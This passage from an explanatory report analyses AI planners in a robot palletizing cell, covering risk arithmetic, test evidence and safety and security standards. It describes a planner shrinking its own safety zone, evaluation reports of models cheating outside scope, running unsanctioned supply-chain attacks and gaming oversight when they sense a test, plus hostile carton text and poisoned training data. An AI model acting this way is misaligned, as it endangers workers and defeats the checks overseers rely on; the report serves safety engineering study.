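*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, counts only adversarial instructions as indirect prompt injection, so the innocent note isn't an injection, but the same words on a hostile carton are. The plant can use the writer's intent to decide whether to phone the shipper or isolate its goods, but knowing that intent doesn't help engineers predict how the cell will react to the next carton.

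Suppose a worker who wants to finish early falsely tells the planner that maintenance has approved full speed during jams. He intends to get past the limit but not to hurt anyone, and he may be the person kneeling beside the pallet. Shah and colleagues define misuse as requiring an intention to cause harm, so this case doesn't qualify. The planner had no way to detect that the approval was false, so the event looks like a mistake, even though the worker caused it by lying.

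Security engineers would have less trouble classifying his lie as an attack. In the IEC's vocabulary, an insider who uses authorized access in unapproved ways can carry out an attack. Baek and colleagues describe a jailbreak as adversarial input, and his lie fits that description if "adversarial" refers to the input's purpose rather than to ill will toward a victim.

Even if the plant's bonus per carton led workers on every shift to tell the same lie, the resulting harm might not be a structural risk. Shah and colleagues use that term only for harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Here, a speed limit that the planner couldn't override would have been enough to prevent the harm.

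This case also shows why the division matters in practice. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment is possible in principle without increasing that risk. They are concerned with future general AI, including robotic agents, but a smaller version of the problem could arise in the cell. If a developer trains the planner to follow instructions more faithfully, so that it stops finding its own routes to the target, the worker's lie may become more effective.

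### Old sabotage and learned habits

When someone poisons training data, the intent can precede the harm by years. Suppose a contractor deletes every recording of a jam under an amber lamp, hoping to cause accidents, and an auditor discovers this six years later. Before the audit, engineers would classify each resulting speed command as history A, a systematic fault caused by a gap in the data. Afterwards, they would classify it as sabotage, even though the planner's weights had not changed.

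A careless data team could have produced the same set of recordings, so no test of the planner could reveal the contractor's intent. Investigators would need records of who changed the data and when. Shah and colleagues count incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons for misalignment, whoever supplied the data. They could also treat the sabotage as misuse, since they allow mixed cases.

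Finding that the contractor acted intentionally is still useful because it gives the developer a reason to check everything else the contractor handled, including data for products that have never shown a problem. A gap left through carelessness would justify searching for similar gaps, but not for traps designed to survive testing.

The last hard case concerns the planner's own intent. Suppose training penalized every stop, and the planner now avoids stops in many small ways. It approaches the pallet from the side where the scanner rarely detects anyone, delays tasks that bring workers into the cell, and narrows the zone when it can. This looks like a strategy, but it could also be a set of habits that training reinforced separately, without the planner predicting what the next zone change will achieve.

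Engineers could try to tell a habit from a strategy in simulation. They could change the cell so that a smaller zone no longer reduces stops, and give the planner the new results. If it kept shrinking the zone, that would suggest a habit. If it left the zone alone and started adjusting something else that did reduce stops, it would be responding strategically to consequences.

This test would help predict whether locking one setting is enough. It would not show that the planner knew the change was forbidden, or that it represented the worker's safety at all. Responding to consequences does not by itself imply intent, since a thermostat does so in a limited way and people don't attribute intent to it.

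Shah and colleagues include both possibilities under misalignment, since a learned habit is an intrinsic reason. One of their hypothetical cases also suggests that the boundary between them may shift. Developers reward a coding system for getting its changes accepted, and it learns to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers give it more permissions and less supervision, it uses this freedom to get changes through without review. In the palletizing cell, a harmless habit of avoiding stops could become dangerous in the same way if an integrator leaves the zone setting open.

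### Disagreement among the taxonomies

Researchers who list threats to AI agents have to decide whether to include misbehavior without an attacker. Baek and colleagues include strategic and deceptive misalignment only where it is "adversarially induced, deliberately implanted, or exploitable as a security failure". They say they don't treat general alignment failures as attacks.

The word "exploitable" covers even the flaw in history A, because anyone who learned about the amber-lamp rule could hold an amber light in front of the camera. A defender of the term could answer that a security survey should include a flaw only after someone has demonstrated the exploit. Baek and colleagues do require at least one concrete attack for the part of their review that covers experiments.

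Their taxonomy also lists reward hacking and specification gaming as threats. They write that the security-relevant cases arise when rewards, evaluator feedback or similar signals "can be manipulated or exploited", but they don't specify by whom. Whether history C belongs in their taxonomy depends on whether the planner itself can be the exploiter or only an adversary can. The early NIST scheme, from the same year, classed reward hacking as a malfunction, so the two documents can classify the same behavior differently.

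Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, take a broader view. They apply a list of fifteen AI agent risks from OWASP, a software security organization, to vehicles in which AI models interpret the driver's wishes and propose maneuvers. The attack surface they describe includes misaligned reasoning and cascading hallucinations, in which one false output misleads later reasoning, although neither requires an attacker. But much of their analysis concerns adversaries who induce unsafe driving, so their approach is closer to ordinary security than the list suggests.

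Feng and colleagues do not use intent to separate safety from security. They define safety in physical AI systems as the ability to remain controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned in the presence of random faults, attacks, unusual environments and badly specified models. They cite TR 5469 as formalizing this merger of safety and security, but that overstates what TR 5469 does, since it leaves the control of malicious actions to others.

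The table applies these approaches to the night shift. The entries are judgments, and those for Eslami and Yu extend a vehicle scheme to a robot cell.

| Approach | A: misread lamp | B: printed carton | C: shrunken zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake or misalignment, depending on what information the planner had | Closest to misuse, if the person who printed it counts as a user and intended harm | Misalignment |
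| Baek and colleagues | A threat only if someone could exploit it | Indirect prompt injection | Unclear, because they don't specify who has to exploit the reward |
| Eslami and Yu | Probably a security risk | Security risk | Security risk |
| Feng and colleagues | A safety problem, whatever the intent | A safety problem, whatever the intent | A safety problem, whatever the intent |

The US definition of a control incident sorts the three histories differently again. Each of these choices suits the purpose of the people who made it, so none is simply an error, but the choice affects what people count. A database of attacks might omit every planner that shrank its own safety zone, while a database of agent risks would include them. A manufacturer that wanted to know how often planners do this would get a different number from each.

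## Whether the risk can be calculated

A manufacturer has to count a planner's past misbehavior and estimate how often the planner will endanger someone in the future. If bad commands occur like ordinary faults, independently of whether the speed limit works, engineers can multiply the rate of bad commands by the probability that the speed limit fails and compare the result with a target. But if the planner or an attacker tends to find the conditions in which the speed limit doesn't work, this calculation can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

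### Demands per year times failures per demand

For a safety function that rarely has to act, the estimate is a simple product:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

In the palletizing cell, a hazardous event occurs when the arm moves too fast near a worker and the speed limit fails to slow it. Suppose the limit has to act once a year (one demand) and fails on 0.5% of demands, which is within the range for SIL 2. That gives 0.005 hazardous events a year, or one every 200 years on average. These figures and the others for the cell below are illustrative. If workers cleared jams on every shift, demands would be far more frequent, and engineers would use an hourly failure rate, which depends on a similar assumption.

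The assumption is that demands do not occur disproportionately in the conditions in which the safety function fails. The 0.005 is an average over all the situations in which the speed limit might have to act, and it is valid only if the cell's real demands are spread over those situations in roughly the same way. This is reasonable for most conventional faults, since a motor fault, for example, is no more likely on a day when the speed limit is out of order.

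Engineers make a similar assumption when they combine layers of protection. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* requires each layer to be independent, meaning that it demonstrably has no potential for common cause failures with any other claimed layer. His examples of layers include the ordinary control system, so an integrator might want credit for both a planner that usually slows down near people and the speed limit beneath it. In history C, the planner could shrink the zone on which the speed limit depends, so the two layers were not independent and the integrator could not multiply their failure probabilities.

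### A rare gap that the planner finds often

Suppose the speed limit also has a design gap. When torn cartons pile up in one corner, the scanner cannot detect a worker kneeling behind them, so the limit always fails. This situation accounts for 1 in 100,000 demands. At one demand a year, the gap adds 0.00001 hazardous events a year to the original 0.005, which is too small an increase for anyone to redesign the cell.

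If the planner steers into the gap on 20% of demands, however, the gap alone causes 0.2 events a year. That is one every five years, and 20,000 times more than before. The full calculation uses *q* for the share of demands that fall into the gap and *p* for the probability of failure everywhere else:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*]

| Share of demands in the gap (*q*) | Events a year from the gap | Events a year from other failures | Total |
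|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.204 |

Once the planner enters the gap on 1 in 200 demands, the gap adds as much to the total as everything else combined. The more often the planner enters it, the less better components help. In the last row, making the hardware ten times more reliable reduces the total only from 0.204 to about 0.2, whereas closing the gap brings it back to 0.005.

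The arithmetic doesn't require the planner to "steer" on purpose. The planner in history A speeds up during jams, which is also when torn cartons pile up. It would send its dangerous command when the scanner was most likely to be blind, even though it has no information about the scanner. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes treating AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence, and this example shows why a safety engineer might agree.

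A repair affects an accidental connection and a search differently. If engineers move the scanner to cover the corner, the planner in history A will still speed up during jams, but the limit will hold. But a planner that avoids slowdowns because they reduce its throughput might find another blind spot. The engineers would then need a new value of *q* for a gap they may not know about.

The formula can also understate the risk when the planner shrinks the zone. In History C, the worker was outside the shrunken zone, so the event placed no demand on the speed limit. An engineer who counted demands from the safety-rated controller's log would find fewer after the planner changed the zone. If the count fell by half, the calculated risk would also fall by half, even though the workers were in more danger. Engineers could instead count the times a worker is near a fast-moving arm, but they would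 need a way to detect the worker that doesn't depend on the zone.

### Why systematic failures get procedures instead of rates

IEC 61508 does not apply this arithmetic to design faults. According to a note in the standard, which Ladkin reproduces, engineers can't accurately quantify the rates of systematic failures because they can't easily predict the events that lead to them. The 0.005 in the example would therefore normally cover broken hardware but not the scanner's blind spot.

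The standard addresses systematic failures by prescribing ways of working, such as quality management, principles of safe design, verification and testing. Schäbe explains in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* that groups of experts compiled these measures from experience. The measures are meant to make systematic failures so rare that they can be neglected compared with random ones. Schäbe writes that nobody has described systematic failures with a probability model because nobody knows how.

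The resulting lists of measures differ from one industry to another. For example, Schäbe found that IEC 61508 requires burn-in (running new components for a while to expose early failures) at SIL 3 and SIL 4, while the railway and aircraft electronics standards he checked don't mention it. Experts may have good reasons for such differences, but the lists are collections of good practice, and nobody has calculated how many design faults each measure removes.

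A high SIL therefore shows partly that the hardware is reliable and partly that the developer followed a demanding process. For a planner, even a demanding process is weaker evidence of safety than usual because, according to TR 5469, most deep learning models will probably need methods that the existing standards do not contain.

Schäbe's article is about hardware, but it includes a distinction that is useful for AI planners. Some changes in a system's surroundings only change its probability of failure, as when a machine part carries a heavier load than it did in the laboratory. Other influences leave no usable probability, and Schäbe gives the example of a hacker attacking a system.

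History A resembles the heavier load. The planner has moved to a plant where amber lamps also light during jams, and engineers could measure how often it speeds up there. History B resembles the hacker. History C could resemble either, depending on whether the planner's tendency to change settings stays the same or shifts each time somebody locks a setting.

An insurer could count attacks across thousands of plants and set a premium, so Schäbe's claim about hackers is too strong if he means that nobody can estimate how likely an attack is. But that count would be little help in predicting whether someone will print a hostile carton for a particular plant, and it would be out of date as soon as attackers learned that such cartons work. Security methods tend to rate the attacker rather than count attacks, as the draft machinery standard prEN 50742 does in its risk scoring.

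### A limit on what the manufacturer may claim

A manufacturer could also try to lower the calculated risk by claiming that its planner almost never sends a dangerous command, so demands on the safety function are rare. Engineers commonly cite part 1 of IEC 61508 as barring a manufacturer from claiming a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for a control system it has not designated as safety-related. The standard is under revision, so a manufacturer would have to confirm the figure in the edition it uses.

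The usual reason for the limit is that lower failure rates are reserved for systems developed as safety systems. The limit would apply to a planner outside the safety function, however well it had performed in tests. At 1 in 100,000 per hour, a cell that runs continuously would have a dangerous planner failure about once every 11 years. A manufacturer with a hundred such cells would have to assume about nine failures a year.

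The manufacturer could avoid the limit by designating the planner as safety-related, but then it would have to develop the planner to a SIL. That is harder than accepting the limit, especially for a Class III model, for which, according to TR 5469, no known methods reduce the risk enough.

This is a sensible protection against optimism, but it restricts only how often the manufacturer may assume that bad commands occur and does not affect when they occur. Suppose a planner produces one demand every 11 years and steers into the scanner's blind spot on 20% of them. The blind spot would then cause about 0.018 hazardous events a year in the cell, 40 times what the ordinary formula gives for that demand rate.

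### What failure-free hours can show

Engineers could run the planner for a long time and count its failures instead of relying on a limit. If the true failure rate is *r* per hour and failures occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

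Showing a failure rate below one in a million per hour takes about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. One cell would need more than 340 years, though a thousand cells could do it in about four months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The same rule applies to demands, so ruling out a gap as large as 1 in 100,000 demand situations takes about 300,000 representative demands without a failure.

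In their classic paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that people sometimes demand of critical software. For example, for someone who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, *n* hours without a failure imply only about an even chance of getting through the next *n* hours without one.

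Simulation can produce millions of hours cheaply, but a simulator built from the same recordings as the planner would probably contain no amber lamps during jams. The planner in history A could therefore pass every simulated hour.

Valiaveedu suggests a more detailed measurement for neural networks that don't change after training. Engineers would divide the inputs into bands, count operating cycles in each band and describe the failure probability with a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain proportions. In the cell, one band might be an empty floor and another a jam with a worker present. This is better than one average for the whole shift, but a gap that covers 1 in 100,000 situations can easily go unnoticed within a band.

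All these methods work only if the inputs in operation resemble the test inputs, and an adversary chooses inputs that don't. Testing with ordinary cartons for three million hours gives engineers almost no information about a carton that someone designed to change the planner's behavior. The attacker needs to find only one wording that works. Because every cell has the same weights, that wording may work in all of them, including the thousand used to shorten the test, which would then fail for the same reason.

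Changing the model also invalidates the bound. A developer that updated the planner every month would collect about 730,000 hours on each version across a thousand cells. Even if no cell failed, those hours would support a bound of only about four failures per million hours, and by then the developer would have replaced that version. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most behavior unchanged, but they would need evidence, because retraining can change behavior that nobody meant to change. For models that keep learning in operation, Valiaveedu recommends comparing each adjustment with the initial behavior.

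A third difficulty arises if the planner can distinguish tests from real work. OpenAI's safety documentation for its model GPT-6 Astra uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how it is graded or monitored, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation. OpenAI currently measures the broader behavior only where the model states its reasoning. If a planner behaved well because it detected a test, those hours would count toward the total but wouldn't show how it behaves on the night shift.

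### How often software agents leave their assigned scope

The likely value of *q* depends on whether capable models look for weak points when the intended route is blocked. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity tests of software agents. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to break into simulated systems, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. Cheating meant going outside those limits or using a prohibited shortcut.

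Every model that AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted it to. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used may miss some attempts. AISI calls this cheating without necessarily implying that the models intended to deceive.

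AISI found no clear trend with capability, so engineers can't infer a planner's tendency to seek gaps from its general ability. AISI suspects that training techniques matter a great deal, which supports the safety view to some extent, because developers can change how they train a model.

AISI then studied a more serious behavior, the supply-chain attack, which harms a target by corrupting software that the target relies on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity contests, where such an attack would have hit open-source developers who had nothing to do with the task.

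The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, for up to 200 turns per run. In most scenarios, the model started with notes describing many failed attempts and had what looked like accidental access to the internet. Other language models simulated everything it interacted with, so no real system was at risk. The researchers had switched off OpenAI's classifiers, which are designed to block such attacks.

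Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still failing at an earlier step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The 29.2% should not replace the invented 20% in the palletizing calculation. Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out this behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary work. It does show that, when the permitted routes seem to have failed, a model can leave its assigned scope far more often than a random process would.

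### A rate that changes with one sentence

Souly and colleagues also took the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behavior and added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra's attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The clearer instruction cut the rate of attacks by more than 80%, which helps integrators who write clear instructions but makes the rate hard to use in a safety calculation. A valve's failure rate may change with temperature, but it doesn't depend this heavily on the wording of its manual. Any rate given for a planner would have to be tied to a particular prompt, and perhaps to the records the planner had built up during the shift. The clearer instruction also didn't prevent every attack, so an integrator couldn't use it as a barrier.

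In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The test software always replied with an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated that as permission in 44% of runs. The rate therefore depended partly on a message that nobody wrote as an approval. The same problem could arise if a planner asks an unattended terminal whether it may change a zone setting.

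OpenAI reported almost the opposite result when it launched Astra. OpenAI built the test using lessons from the Hugging Face attack, and gave models difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards used in production. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

| Test | Behavior counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cheating analysis | Out-of-scope or prohibited shortcuts | 12.6% | No figure |
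| Souly and colleagues | Attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's launch test | Going beyond the permitted targets | 48% | 0% |

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its new model behaves better, but the two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the tests used different scenarios and counted different actions. Two reasonable tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, so neither provides a failure rate for a third setting, such as a factory.

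Simulation awareness adds further doubt. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real and sometimes justified an attack by saying they were fake. It was sometimes wrong, and once dismissed a 64-character code as fake after counting 63 characters. Souly and colleagues think this awareness may have contributed to the behavior, but they can't say how much of the difference between models it explains. They still find the behavior concerning, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

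Researchers can reduce some of this uncertainty by reconstructing incidents. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI simulated responses using information from the transcripts of its July incident, then built 100 varied scenarios to study how common such attacks are. A planner's developer could do the same after history C by varying the layout, prompt and throughput target in a simulator. This might show which conditions make zone changes more common, even if it couldn't provide one reliable rate.

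### From a simulated network to a robot cell

A tendency to search matters more if the search is likely to succeed. In December 2026, AISI reported on tests in a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), in every completed run GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra gained the administrative access they had been told to obtain, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

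The designers had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This happened even though a security company had helped build the network and the UK's NCSC had helped review its architecture. AISI lists the error among the limits of its result, along with disabled safeguards and the absence of human defenders. But it is also a fair example of how a capable agent can use a gap that careful reviewers miss.

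These models were told to attack, so the result is evidence of their ability but not of whether they would look for attacks without being told to. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, about two factory shifts. A planner with comparable ability and some reason to use it would have much more time if it ran every night.

The comparison with robots is weak in other ways too. A model in a hacking contest is already assigned to break into systems, so attacking the wrong one is a smaller step than it would be for a model stacking cartons. The palletizing planner may also be a much less capable model, with a short list of permitted commands and no internet access. None of the AISI tests measured how often a planner moves a machine into a gap in its safety functions.

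On the other hand, a palletizing planner meets the same obstacle on every shift, and it has records of which actions reduced slowdowns. Even a small tendency to change settings could matter if the first successful change stayed in place. In history C, the planner had to shrink the zone only once to expose every worker who later stood outside it.

Engineers can still calculate part of the risk. They can estimate *p* from hardware data and count real exposures from records that the planner can't edit. The cautious choice for *q* is 1 for any gap the planner can reach. At one demand a year, that gives one hazardous event a year, which is probably far too high as a forecast. But it means the manufacturer can't rely on a low estimate of how often the planner will find a gap, and must instead show that the planner can't reach one.

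## Which standards apply and who assesses

A manufacturer that claims its planner can't reach a gap in the safety functions has to convince an assessor. On the safety route, the assessor may be a colleague in another department or an outside testing company. On the security route, it may be a certification body or the plant that buys the cell. The planner itself may have no assessor outside the manufacturer. This section uses the example of a palletizing cell for sale in the European Union, where one machinery law covers both accidents and attacks.

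### From a list of hazards to a rated speed limit

The safety route begins with ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. The manufacturer sets the limits of the machine's use, lists the hazards and estimates each risk. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Finnish research center VTT, gives the standard's order of remedies as inherently safe design, then safeguards such as the speed limit, then information for users.

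For a robot cell, the manufacturer also applies ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the conveyor, the scanner and the floor where people walk. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects robot safety, so even an integrator who follows only the safety standards has to consider attackers.

The speed limit then needs a reliability target. Under ISO 13849-1, engineers choose it based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. In the cell, the injury could be serious, workers enter only to clear jams, and someone kneeling beside the pallet could hardly get out of the way. This combination gives performance level d (PL d), the second highest of five. Malm and colleagues put PL d at fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. Engineers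 who prefer IEC 62061, the machinery standard that uses SILs, would aim for SIL 2.

Almost all the evidence concerns the scanner, the safety-rated controller and the arm's ability to slow down. An assessor would look at circuit diagrams, failure rates and test records, and would consider the planner only as a cause of demands on the safety function. This route doesn't require anyone to examine the training recordings, so the speed limit could pass every check without anyone finding the mistake in history A.

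ISO 13849-1 is more useful for history C because it requires manufacturers to protect safety parameters set through software against unauthorized changes. Leaving the zone setting open therefore probably breached an ordinary safety standard, whatever the planner did with it. The integrator could reply that it opened the setting on purpose so the planner could adapt the zone to different pallets. The assessor would then have to find out which changes the planner was authorized to make, and couldn't determine that from the network permissions alone.

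### How independent the assessor has to be

Makers of programmable safety devices, such as the safety-rated controller, commonly use IEC 61508. Its 2010 edition requires a functional safety assessment and sets a minimum level of independence for the assessor. For the design phases, that minimum rises with the SIL.

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
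| SIL 2 | An independent person or an independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department or an independent organization |
| SIL 4 | An independent organization |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, how independent the assessor must be depends on the company's experience with similar designs, the complexity of the system, and the novelty of the design and technology. An unfamiliar or complex design calls for the more independent assessor. For a SIL 2 speed limit built from proven parts, a colleague who did not work on the design might therefore be enough.

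A learned planner would count as complex and novel, so if it carried out a safety function at SIL 3, IEC 61508 would indicate assessment by an outside organization. But the palletizing planner carries out no safety function, so it has no SIL and the table doesn't apply to it. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes no assessor for the planner, even though it is the most novel component in the cell.

This follows from how the standard divides the work, and it has a reasonable defense. If the speed limit is independent of the planner and reliable enough, an assessor can ignore the planner's internal workings. That independence was missing in History C, so the assessor has to check for it rather than assume it.

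An assessor who does examine a learned component also lacks settled criteria. TR 5469 offers guidance, and ISO and IEC planned the TS 22440 series to turn it into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. All the parts were still drafts in 2025, so a manufacturer would have to check their current status before citing one in a contract. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and following one doesn't by itself give a product any special status under EU law.

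### Where IEC 61508 hands over to a security analysis

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions attackers. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces the relevant clauses. The most important, 7.4.2.3 in Part 1, requires engineers to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If such an action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, "a security threats analysis should be carried out".

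In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Engineers must therefore consider attackers when they list hazards, but they could skip analyzing the attack itself and still claim to follow the standard. Clause 7.5.2.2 similarly recommends a vulnerability analysis once someone has identified a threat. Both clauses refer to IEC 62443 for guidance. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, instead requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

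History B meets the condition for a handover if the engineers could have foreseen the printed carton. It is hard to deny that they could have, now that researchers have published attacks on robots that use objects in their surroundings. History A doesn't meet the condition, because the planner had permission to set the speed and nobody meant any harm.

Whether history C calls for a security analysis depends on the meaning of "unauthorised". Nobody had approved the change to the zone, but the network let the planner make it. The clause doesn't limit unauthorized action to people. If authorization means somebody's approval, the change calls for a security analysis. If it means technical permission, the change stays with the safety engineers, who may have assumed that access rights were someone else's job.

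*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* also lists three ways a malicious intrusion can affect a safety case: it can cause a hazard, make an existing hazard more frequent than the engineers assumed, or stop a safety function from working. The carton in history B makes dangerous speed commands more frequent. The planner in history C weakens the safety function, which affects the cell as an intrusion would, although there is no intruder.

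Even a compulsory handover can leave a gap. OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, part of a specification for safety communication between machines, excludes security from the compliance tests on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms are secure enough. It requires a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the final application. Whoever assembles the cell is left to do that analysis, and in history C this was the company that left the zone setting open.

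### The security route and its certificates

IEC 62443 divides the assessment among several companies. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops a product, Part 4-2 covers the security of individual components, and Part 3-3 covers the complete system. In the palletizing cell, the planner's developer might seek a certificate under Part 4-1, the safety-rated controller's maker under Part 4-2, and the integrator under Part 3-3.

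Independent certification bodies assess conformity, according to a notice in IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, and the IEC doesn't issue these certificates itself. In the ISASecure program, the certification bodies include exida and TÜV Rheinland. Both also certify functional safety, so a manufacturer could hire either one for both certifications. The two certificates would still rest on different evidence. IEC 62443 certification is generally voluntary unless a customer or a law requires it.

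For Part 4-1, an assessor looks for evidence such as threat models, security tests and records of how the supplier handled reported vulnerabilities. Parts 3-3 and 4-2 group their technical requirements under seven headings:

- identification and authentication
- use control, which means enforcing each user's privileges
- system integrity
- data confidentiality
- restricted data flow
- timely response to events
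- availability of resources

An assessor who checked use control and restricted data flow would probably find that the planner's network could write to the zone setting. This is a strong practical argument for the security route, because an assessor can find the weakness in history C with an ordinary checklist, without predicting what a planner might do with it.

The checklist is less helpful for history B. Part 3-3 requires a control system to validate inputs that directly affect its actions, and text on a carton affected the arm. An engineer can check that a speed value is a number within a range, but no comparable rule separates a harmless label from a sentence the planner will act on. The assessor could ask for test results with cartons bearing hostile text, but passing those tests would cover only the wordings tested.

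None of the seven headings catches history A, in which the genuine planner used a permission it was meant to have.

### A draft standard that looks at the effect on safety

In December 2025, CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, circulated a draft standard, prEN 50742, for its members to comment on by 27 February 2026. The draft sits between the two routes and covers protection against corruption, meaning accidental or intentional changes that could make a machine dangerous. Manufacturers already working to IEC 62443 can use that series as a basis (approach B). Others can use approach A, which has its own requirements, including a set of safety-related security levels.

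Unusually for a security document, the draft's introduction states that the probability of someone using a vulnerability maliciously "cannot be predicted", and that engineers can assess the risk only by its impact on functional safety. It also states that vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards. That seems right for the cell, since an arm moving fast near a worker belongs on the ISO 12100 hazard list whether or not anyone attacks.

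The next table applies this premise to histories B and C. Its entries are judgments about the invented cell. They compare the need for protection without assigning numbered levels, because those levels could change before the standard is final.

| Question | B: printed carton | C: shrunken zone |
|---|---|---|
| What is corrupted? | The planner's view of its task | The setting that defines the protected area |
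| Does the change reach the safety function? | No | Yes |
| Does the speed limit still protect the worker? | Yes, if it works | No |
| Relative need for protection | Lower | Higher |

The ranking is clearer than under the IEC 62443 security levels, where history C fitted SL 1, 2 or 3 depending on the column. The planner's motive, if it had one, doesn't matter here. The draft covers both accidents and intentional corruption that isn't malicious, so the manufacturer can assess the open setting without deciding which one the zone change was.

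History B fits the draft less well than it first appears. The draft applies to hardware that transmits signals or data, and to software and data, if they could influence safety. The camera transmits the image of the carton accurately, and nobody alters the planner's software or stored settings. An assessor could reasonably argue that nothing was corrupted, even though the planner was misled.

The scope creates another difficulty if the planner runs on the developer's servers. It covers interfaces to external systems but not the systems themselves, so the assessor would examine the connection that carries the commands but not the model that produces them. The draft also leaves out the role of the user, which in the cell is the plant that sets the throughput target.

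### Why the two assessments stay separate

Malm and colleagues compared standards, reviewed published methods and talked with companies that build heavy machines to find out whether a single assessment for both routes would be useful. They conclude that engineers should usually keep the analyses separate but cooperate when identifying risks and choosing remedies.

Their main reason is that the two fields have different objectives. Safety engineers aim to prevent accidents, while security engineers aim to prevent cyberattacks or limit their effects, so a merged analysis could give too much attention to improbable events. Another reason to estimate the risks separately is that performance levels and SILs don't convert into security levels. Malm and colleagues, citing the IEC's 2023 machinery specification, report no direct correlation between them. For example, a speed limit may have a very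 low failure rate but a configuration password that everyone in the plant knows.

Safety and security assessments also involve different people and follow different schedules. Engineers usually repeat a safety assessment when the machine changes or an accident reveals a new risk. A security assessment may also need repeating when a new threat appears, even if the machine hasn't changed. This division is less clear for an AI planner, because an update may change both the mistakes it makes and its ability to get past barriers. Each update therefore gives both teams a reason to reassess it.

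Malm and colleagues list conditions under which a joint assessment can help, including a shared system, shared stakeholders, the same timing and similar aims. A palletizing cell with a planner meets several of them. A joint session would be especially valuable for history C, because the safety engineer knows what the zone does and the security engineer knows who can change it. If they worked separately, each could approve part of the arrangement without noticing a danger that is apparent only when they share what they know.

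They also recommend working from the top down when combining results. In a fault tree, for instance, engineers start with the injury and trace it back to possible causes, so an attacker and a broken scanner can appear in the same diagram. Working upward from every component is more thorough for single failures, but laborious if the team must consider both safety and security at each step.

Malm and colleagues also object that STPA-Sec cannot guarantee a complete security analysis on its own, because it doesn't examine the effects of threats imposed from outside. They suggest combining it with STRIDE, a Microsoft method that prompts engineers to look for six kinds of threat, such as impersonation and tampering. For the cell, engineers already looking for dangerous speed commands would also look for ways to deceive the planner.

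The study compares methods on paper and through discussions, so it doesn't show whether separate or joint teams prevent more accidents. The companies did report that they kept the processes separate and had no settled way to choose a security method. According to CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), the IEC's technical report TR 63069 offers practical guidance on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. But a technical report contains no binding requirements, so neither team has to follow it.

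### What EU machinery law requires

Standards are mostly voluntary, but the law behind them is binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Malm and colleagues explain that the old rules covered reasonably foreseeable misuse but left sabotage to criminal law. Under the new rules, a manufacturer may be held responsible if an attacker could get into its machine too easily.

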